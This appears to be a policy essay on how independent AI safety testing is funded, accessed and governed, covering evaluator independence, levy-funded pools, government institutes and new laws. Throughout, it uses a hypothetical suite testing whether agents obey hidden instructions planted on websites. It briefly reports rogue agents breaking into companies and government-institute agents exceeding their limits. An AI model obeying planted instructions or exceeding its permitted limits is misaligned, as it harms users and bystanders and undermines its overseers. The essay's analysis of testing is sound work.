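An evaluator also depends on what the developer's employees are willing to tell it. In October 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

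OpenAI disputed that account, saying it remained committed to embedding outside assessors, was finalising contracts with them and would announce details within weeks. It also pointed to its existing work with METR and Redwood Research.

The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other. An employee could have good reasons for sharing information with an evaluator and still break a rule about sensitive information. Enforcing that rule could frighten people who had done nothing wrong, even if the company had good reasons to enforce it. Outsiders can't say whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three employees shared and what the rules allowed.

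Evaluators have reason to want explicit rules about talking to staff. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. If the contract specifies which employees an evaluator may interview and what those employees may disclose, an employee doesn't have to guess whether she will be fired for an honest answer.

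### Depending on access

A tester that takes no money from developers still needs their permission to examine an unreleased model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR has disclosed that work with non-public models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR.

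Developers can also weaken a test by allowing too little time for it. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test it. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, says in its standard that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

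Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the connection limits how many requests they can make. This restricts what they can find. Suppose an agent obeys a hidden instruction in one run out of 500, and the connection allows 100 runs a day. A tester with 20 days can do 2,000 runs and has a 98 per cent chance of seeing the fault. With four days, the tester can do only 400 runs, and the chance falls to 55 per cent. Even without pressure to be lenient, an honest tester with four days would report finding no fault almost half the time.

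Personal ties between evaluators and AI companies are harder to regulate than time. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR has disclosed that it shares an office building with some employees of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

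Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers. That seems right for such a small field, so a rule against all personal ties would exclude many of the best testers. A narrower rule is more practical. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a recommendation that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares.

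They also say that evaluators and developers' employees often share ideas about which risks matter. If both groups worry mostly about catastrophes, independent evaluators may in good faith overlook the same everyday faults as the developer. Bringing in people from other fields would help with this more than stricter financial rules would.

### Conditions and levels of assurance

Readers can allow for these weaknesses if they know about them. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations and includes questions about how the evaluation was done and about conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. SecureBio's disclosure about Astra, for example, shows that OpenAI allowed four days rather than 20. This protection is modest, because the standard can't make a developer grant more time and a disclosure helps only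 people who read it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more ambitious scheme, with four AI Assurance Levels that show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular AI system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

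AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach AAL-2, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. The paper says that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so a determined developer might still deceive even good auditors.

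The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. An audit should state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and should expire automatically when they no longer do. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They would therefore probably benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know better than most people what developers withhold.

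Some access problems have technical solutions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. A similar arrangement would let the builder of the hidden-instruction suite test an unreleased agent without giving the developer the planted texts to train on, at least until the developer needed to see some of them to fix a fault.

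### A common fund

A levy on all developers could pay testers without giving any one developer control over them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the leading companies each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. In July 2025 that was roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which they compare to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would choose and pay the testers, and would rotate them so that none worked with the same developer for too long.

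Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make contributions compulsory. Under their proposal, an oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't choose a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures, because a bonus for failures would reward evaluators for reporting trivial faults.

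The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body with similar functions. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, use industry fees to pay for audits and help new auditors enter the market, and assign auditors to companies as a neutral intermediary. Developers that wanted an audit would not choose their own auditor.

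In the travel-agent example, assigning testers neutrally would stop the owners of unsafe agents from seeking out lenient ones. If accreditation also removed the lenient testers, customers could treat every pass as a pass from a strict tester, which is worth $73,000. But developers might avoid the system, an interested party might gain control of it, or it might cost too much.

The fees are opt-in, so there is a serious risk that developers will avoid them. Suppose three of the six invented developers know that their agents are safe and the other three have doubts about theirs. The safe ones have a reason to join, and if they all do, customers can guess why the others haven't, which puts pressure on the others to join too. But if one safe developer stays out because the fee is too high for a small company, those with doubts can give the same excuse. The fee therefore has to be low for small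 developers, and customers have to know who could have joined and didn't, though compulsory membership would be simpler.

A developer can also join and then withhold evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to an arbitrator and allow evaluators to report that the evidence was insufficient. A developer then couldn't pass by hiding a problem, although it might prefer a verdict of "insufficient evidence" to a fail. A developer could also change the model after the test, so Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular version. But they note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. An evaluation lasting 20 business days would take up almost half of that time.

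Capture is when an institution comes to serve the interests of those it is supposed to oversee. With a clearinghouse, developers can no longer influence testers by choosing them, but they can lobby the clearinghouse. So can established auditors, which would benefit from accreditation rules that keep out new competitors. The Federation argues for private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to political influence. The same concern applies to the clearinghouse, which would be a federal body overseeing those auditors. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to shield the oversight body from political shifts, and they want a committee with fixed terms to assign the work under published rules.

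Voluntary funding can also lead to capture. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially worth $130 million over six years, for the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. The board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust. Members of a voluntary testing fund would have similar power over the fund each time their contributions came up for renewal.

Financial auditing, the model for both proposals, only partly supports them. American public companies must pay a fee to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The board is therefore a good precedent for a levy that funds supervision, but a weak one for neutral assignment.

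The cost looks manageable. At the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range, one company's contribution would be more than three times what METR received in 2024. Good testers are harder to find than money. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so a large new fund might at first raise testers' pay more than it increases the amount of testing. A neutral administrator may also choose testers badly, because the developer often knows best which ones understand its systems.

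Kalkar and colleagues' fund would have separate budgets, including one for evaluations of particular systems and one for shared methods and training. The reasons for pooling money differ between these two. A developer could reasonably pay the whole cost of evaluating its own agent, provided somebody else chose the tester. Shared work such as the hidden-instruction suite invites free riding, so a levy would help to pay for it even if every tester were honest.

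## What governments can supply, require or pay for

Governments can test AI models for safety themselves, require developers to have someone else test them, or use a compulsory levy to pay others to do it. The public-good argument suggests that too little testing will happen without help, but it doesn't establish which kind of help governments should give.

### Financing, requiring and running

Suppose a government pays the $5 million for the hypothetical hidden-instruction suite and gives it away. All six developers can use it, so it produces $12 million of value. Taxes discourage some work and investment. If that loss is 30 cents for each dollar of tax, the suite costs $6.5 million in total and the net gain is $5.5 million. That is still more than the $3 million gain when a private owner charges $4 million and shuts out the small developers. But developers don't have to run the free suite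 or fix the problems it finds.

If the government instead requires every agent to pass the suite, a careless developer can't ignore it. But someone still has to build the suite, and the requirement gives a lot of power to whoever owns the only approved one. A small developer that would have refused to pay more than $1 million now has to buy the suite or withdraw its agent. If it earns $3 million a year from the agent, the suite's owner can charge almost that much. A government that requires a test should therefore make sure that competing tests exist, limit the price, or supply the test itself.

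Government staff could also run the suite. Officials would see the results first-hand, and the tester wouldn't depend on developers' fees. Unless the law gives officials access, though, they can test only the unreleased agents that developers choose to show them.

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that safety evaluations need political support, both through money from grants and state contracts and through rules that give the results some effect, such as conditions for releasing a model. Services that check a narrower range of risks often need neither, because customers already want them. In roughly the same way, a company has more reason to protect its own card details than a stranger's website.

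### The British and American institutes

The two best-known government institutes mainly run tests, and neither can force a developer to hand over a model.

| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Evaluate advanced AI, do safety research and exchange information | Test commercial models, especially for national security risks, and help to develop best practice |
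| Money | An initial £100 million, announced in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI | $10 million a year |
| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with five leading developers |
| What it publishes | Software, know-how, some results and an account of its own test failures in July 2026 | It has stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems perform |

This description of AISI's mandate is based on its plans as quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). The two sums aren't directly comparable because one is a starting grant and the other is an annual budget.

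The American centre gets a lot of access for its size. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that experts from other government agencies can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which few private evaluators could offer.

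Government bodies also supply some public goods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, has published a guide to automated evaluations, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It covers designing a test, writing the code, running it and finding bugs. Anyone can use the guide, including developers that would never give officials access to their models.

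Other government work is closer to a club good. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which included CAISI, announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If the data stay private, a government may be a good owner because it has no model of its own to sell.

### Tests that only officials see

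The officials who run a secret test learn the results, and usually the developer does too. Nobody else learns which agent is safer, and another developer whose agent has the same fault may not hear about it.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates classified tests of AI models' hacking skills. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the tests, and the order also sets a period for government review before release. If a model meets a classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which include firms that run critical infrastructure. Developers can decline to take part. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, by the law firm Alston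 & Bird, notes that the order disclaims any authority to require a licence or clearance.

The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public therefore couldn't see the tests' rules or results.

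Secret tests can still make the public safer. A developer may repair its model, and a power company with early access to the model may fix its systems before criminals can use it. Officials have good reason to hide the test items, which could include working attacks, but they could say which models they tested, for how long, and whether each crossed the threshold.

The order also lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outsider could then catch the agency's errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres such as MITRE's as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities, and they don't depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. But they do depend on the government, so they would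 be better at catching an honest technical mistake than at resisting political pressure.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest different reports for different readers. The developer and the oversight body would get the full findings. A company using the model would get the parts relevant to its use, and standard-setters would get anonymous findings from many evaluations. The public would get a short statement of the result, the conditions of the test and its limitations. Officials could also publish such a statement about a secret test, though readers would have to trust the result.

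### Lessons from nine other industries

Whether a government should do the testing itself may depend on what it is testing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, covering aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. It divides an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and looks at who did each.

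Aviation and radio devices are near opposite ends. Public bodies are heavily involved in all three stages of certifying an aircraft. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the public body only checks the auditors. From these patterns Stein and colleagues derived a three-step rule:

1. *Ask how critical the audit is.* An audit is more critical if the risks are uncertain, failures could badly hurt outsiders, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the information is sensitive. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that it appoints.
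2. *Ask who can do the work efficiently.* This depends on who has, or could build, the staff, expertise and access. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
3. *Choose the auditor whose strengths fit.* Public bodies are usually the most independent but slow to expand. Auditors that the company selects are more flexible but have a reason to be lenient. The company's own staff know the product best.

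The rule divides AI safety testing between public bodies and the private market. Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or experts they appoint, to do safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information, such as how the model might help someone build a weapon. They think a private market under public oversight could handle audits of a developer's management, most security audits, and tests that only involve asking a model questions and reading its answers. Under this division, private testers would do routine runs of the hidden-instruction suite.

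The first step resembles the earlier argument about spillovers, because customers won't pay for audits that mainly protect other people. But harm to outsiders is only one of the step's four parts. If a test protects millions of strangers but is also cheap, standard and free of secrets, a public body could require it and let others run it.

Stein and colleagues also estimated how many people a public body would need by scaling the number of public staff who worked on each kind of audit to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion. This gave 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They concluded that AI would need hundreds if it proved as critical as those industries. The range is too wide for planning a budget, and they acknowledge that an industry's size is a poor guide to how many audits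 it needs. Even so, the American centre's $10 million a year would provide only $50,000 each for 200 people, with nothing left for computing time.

Stein and colleagues describe who does the audits in nine cases, but they didn't measure whether any of the regimes worked. They assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the conditions. Aviation is a reason for caution, because a public body can be deeply involved in an audit and still leave important judgments to the company. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019.

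### Who should write the test

The best organisation to run a test may not be the best one to write it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four routes for developing an evaluation:

- *A government institute develops it alone.* The institute can use classified information and is independent of developers, but this is expensive and does little to help outside testers grow.
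- *The institute hires experts to work with it.* It gains specialist knowledge and can still supervise the work, though coordinating everyone takes time and money.
- *Outsiders develop it with a grant.* They can experiment, and several teams can check one another's results, but the government has less control over quality.
- *An AI developer writes it, by choice or because the law requires it.* The developer has the expertise and the model, and a reason to write an easy test.

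They then give criteria for choosing a route. The abstract mentions nine, but the section explaining them lists only eight, four about the risk and four about the testing method. The table applies them to the invented suite.

| Criterion | The hidden-instruction suite |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Security researchers inside and outside government have it |
| Sensitive information | Some working attacks, but nothing classified |
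| Urgency | High, since people already plant such instructions on websites |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Developers care more about customers than about strangers |
| Access to the model | An ordinary account is enough for most of the work |
| Cost | $5 million, more than any one of the six developers would pay |
| Skill with the method | The team needs to know how agents work and how to attack them |
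| Ease of checking | Fairly easy, since another team can try the suite on agents with known faults |

Thurnherr and colleagues would first use the criteria to identify who could develop a test, then choose among those candidates by speed, independence and how easily officials could detect a bad test. The first stage rules out hardly anyone for the suite. The second counts against leaving the suite to an AI developer, though less than it would if nobody could check the work, so a grant to outsiders looks best.

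They give a similar example of tests, done through ordinary access, of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. For these, they recommend that governments fund several outside teams and perhaps also require developers to produce some tests that others can verify. They would have government develop in-house any test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model.

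In the invented case, six complete suites from different teams would cost $30 million and mostly duplicate one another. It would probably be better value to fund one suite and give a second team a smaller grant to look for faults in it. Engineers found many faults in SWE-bench Verified even after three experts had reviewed every problem.

### What the laws require

Most of the new American laws involve independent verification organisations (IVOs), third-party evaluators that a government licenses or designates. The laws differ in whether anyone has to use one.

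| Measure | Whose AI gets tested | Who does the testing | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer; the EU's AI Office may also test | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | Auditors financially independent of frontier companies | From 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No one has to take part | IVOs designated by the state | Designation by 2028 |
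| California AB 1405 | No one has to take part | Auditors on a state register | Registration by 2029 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Companies that volunteer | Up to five IVOs approved by the state | Passed in May 2026 |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress | Very large frontier developers, every six months | IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department | Introduced in July 2026 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | The companies and an external auditor | Signed in September 2026 |

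The details of the American laws and the bill come from Kalkar and colleagues, who give the Connecticut bill's number as HB 5222, though sources differ on this. Of the measures in force or enacted, only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo regular outside audits. Illinois has no official list of who qualifies as an auditor, so a developer that needs one there could look for one that California has already vetted. This might help California too, because its laws create a supply of recognised auditors but no demand for them.

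An audit does not have to include new tests of a model. The Illinois audits concern developers' assessments of catastrophic risk. An auditor who mostly reads documents could confirm that a developer assessed its risks as promised and still miss a fault that only an experiment would reveal.

The EU relies first on developers to evaluate their own models. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) explains that Article 55 covers these evaluations, while Article 92 covers evaluations by the AI Office and outside experts. The AI Office can use Article 92 when a company's information isn't enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate serious risks. This gives the EU a legal right to demand access, which AISI and the American centre lack. Even if officials rarely use this power, it can still matter, because a developer that expects an inspection has a reason to be honest in its own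 report.

The White House accord commits companies to much less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it. The accord may reassure each signatory that its competitors have made the same promises, but promising to hire an auditor provides little assurance if the company can choose a lenient one.

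Several of these measures cover only catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical fault, at $100 million, is well below that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluation regime built around catastrophes will neglect the more common harms that appear when a hospital or an employer uses a model. While testers are scarce, a high threshold reserves them for the worst cases, but it relies on liability and goodwill to address most of the harm to strangers described earlier.

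### Regulatory markets and private governance

Some proposals would have private organisations do much of what a regulator does. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Developers must buy services from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government supervises the regulators and can take away their licences.

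For AI agents, the target might be that hidden instructions succeed in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. One private regulator might require a test suite, and another a design that separates the user's instructions from the text of web pages. The regulators would compete to meet the target cheaply, and could pay engineers more than a ministry does.

Competition could also favour the most lenient regulator, as it did with credit ratings. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government check results and punish regulators that miss the target. This works well if failures are common and visible. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one each supervise six developers, and each developer's chance of causing a serious accident in a year is 2 per cent under the strict regulator and 4 per cent under the lenient one. If the accidents are independent, the strict regulator has an 89 per cent chance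 of an accident-free year and the lenient one 78 per cent. Even over five years, the lenient regulator has a 29 per cent chance of no serious accidents. The government would have to test some agents itself to tell the two regulators apart, so it would still need expert staff.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

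A certificate that protects developers from liability can preserve their incentive to test if it requires testing. With full liability, the suite was worth $3 million to a small developer, mostly because using it avoided damages. If a certificate protected the developer from those damages but required it to use the suite, the suite would still be worth $3 million, because the developer would get no protection without it. Ball's proposal might not cover those damages, since hidden instructions aren't the customer's misuse.

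The incentive disappears when the protection covers a fault that the certification tests don't check for, such as a new attack, because a certified developer no longer has to worry about lawsuits over it. The private body therefore has to update its tests quickly and be willing to withdraw a certificate from a paying customer. Connecticut's pilot offers a weaker reward, "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which leaves more of the incentive in place because a court can still find against a company that passed.

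### The case against government testing

The most obvious weakness of public institutes is their exposure to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to run the American centre, but held the job for only four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. A government in a dispute with a developer isn't obviously a neutral judge of that developer's models, whatever its testers think.

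Governments can reduce this problem by establishing an institute by law and giving its director a fixed term. As of May 2026, the American centre had no permanent legal standing. Thurnherr and colleagues also want many testers with different funding sources, so that an institute doesn't become a "single point of failure". Outside testers that depend on government grants give less protection than they appear to, since the same minister may be able to cut both their funding and the institute's.

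Another objection is that AI developers can pay far more than the civil service, which makes it hard for governments to hire skilled testers. A tester who doesn't know how to get the best out of a model will underestimate what it can do. Britain has shown that governments can still recruit skilled people. AISI's early senior staff included Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Some people will accept less money for work they think is important. But hiring from developers brings back the worry about personal ties, and Britain had the advantage of starting with a generous budget.

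Governments also buy things slowly, because they tend to be careful with taxpayers' money. That care is usually good, but leading developers release a new model about every two months. If hiring a contractor takes six months, the work will begin three models late. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies agree terms in advance with a pool of accredited experts who can be called on at short notice. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest fast grants. Both ideas would help more with small jobs than with large ones, where governments should probably compare bids.

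Dependence on voluntary access may be the most serious weakness. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluations were at companies' discretion, which led to uneven quality and limited access for outsiders. The American agreements of 2026 show that companies can grant more access, but they could also grant less. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists access first among the requirements for effective testing.

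A law can require access, as the EU's does, but it might also make developers more guarded. A company that now shares unreleased safeguards with AISI might give an inspector only what the law requires. The best arrangement may be a legal minimum that officials rarely need to enforce. Developers could not refuse basic testing, but they could still share more with testers they trust.

Someone also has to check the government's tests. AISI's agents went beyond their limits in July 2026, and AISI is a comparatively open institute. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* proposes an independent body to audit the methods and results of everyone who evaluates models under the EU AI Act, including the AI Office. The body would also decide which outside evaluators are fit for the work, so it would need to be independent of both evaluators and developers.

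None of these objections is a strong argument against government funding for testing methods that anyone can use. Even if a minister closed an institute over an unwelcome finding, it would be hard to withdraw software that thousands of people had already copied.

### Countries that use AI but can't test it

Most countries have no leading AI developer and little influence over those that exist. They can use published tests for free, but testing an agent in English doesn't show how it behaves in Kiswahili, and a foreign institute won't necessarily test for the frauds that are common in Nairobi.

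Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied three joint exercises by ten government institutes. Kenya's was the only African institute. In the July 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers created new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material and marked answers. The published records don't show them running any models. The lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own methods.

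Automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people most likely to notice a bad score in Kiswahili had little control over the software that produced it. Adan and colleagues can't show that this caused the errors, or say whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada is much richer than Kenya and had no documented runs either, so money alone doesn't explain how the work was divided.

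Adan and colleagues also looked at twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They rated two as highly independent, one led from Uganda and one from South Africa. In both, the local team controlled the design of the work and its resources. Where African teams designed a test but relied on others for computers or model access, they rated the project partially independent at most. This is partly because their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat a test.

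Some projects needed little computing power. The Ugandan team used about 20 hours on advanced chips for one study, and a European-led project using scans from African hospitals ran on a single consumer graphics card. But none of the benchmarking projects had documented access to models before release, so their results came too late to influence it. Adan and colleagues recommend that each partner in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They also want multi-year funding, since free computing credits run out when a project ends.

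Richer countries often leave testing to companies too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Ninety mentioned self-assessment, 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, and some did both. The rules usually brought in outsiders when a product needed certification, after the developer had made most of its decisions. Only New South Wales and India had provisions on testing whether people can stop or override a system.

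A government that can't inspect a foreign AI developer can still regulate the local companies that buy from it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires the financial institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A large bank may be able to get information from a developer that would ignore a small country's regulator, because the bank can take its business elsewhere. But regulating buyers doesn't help someone who uses a free chatbot at home, because no company negotiates with the developer on her behalf. It also doesn't help a local shop if an AI agent that nobody in the country bought tampers with its website.
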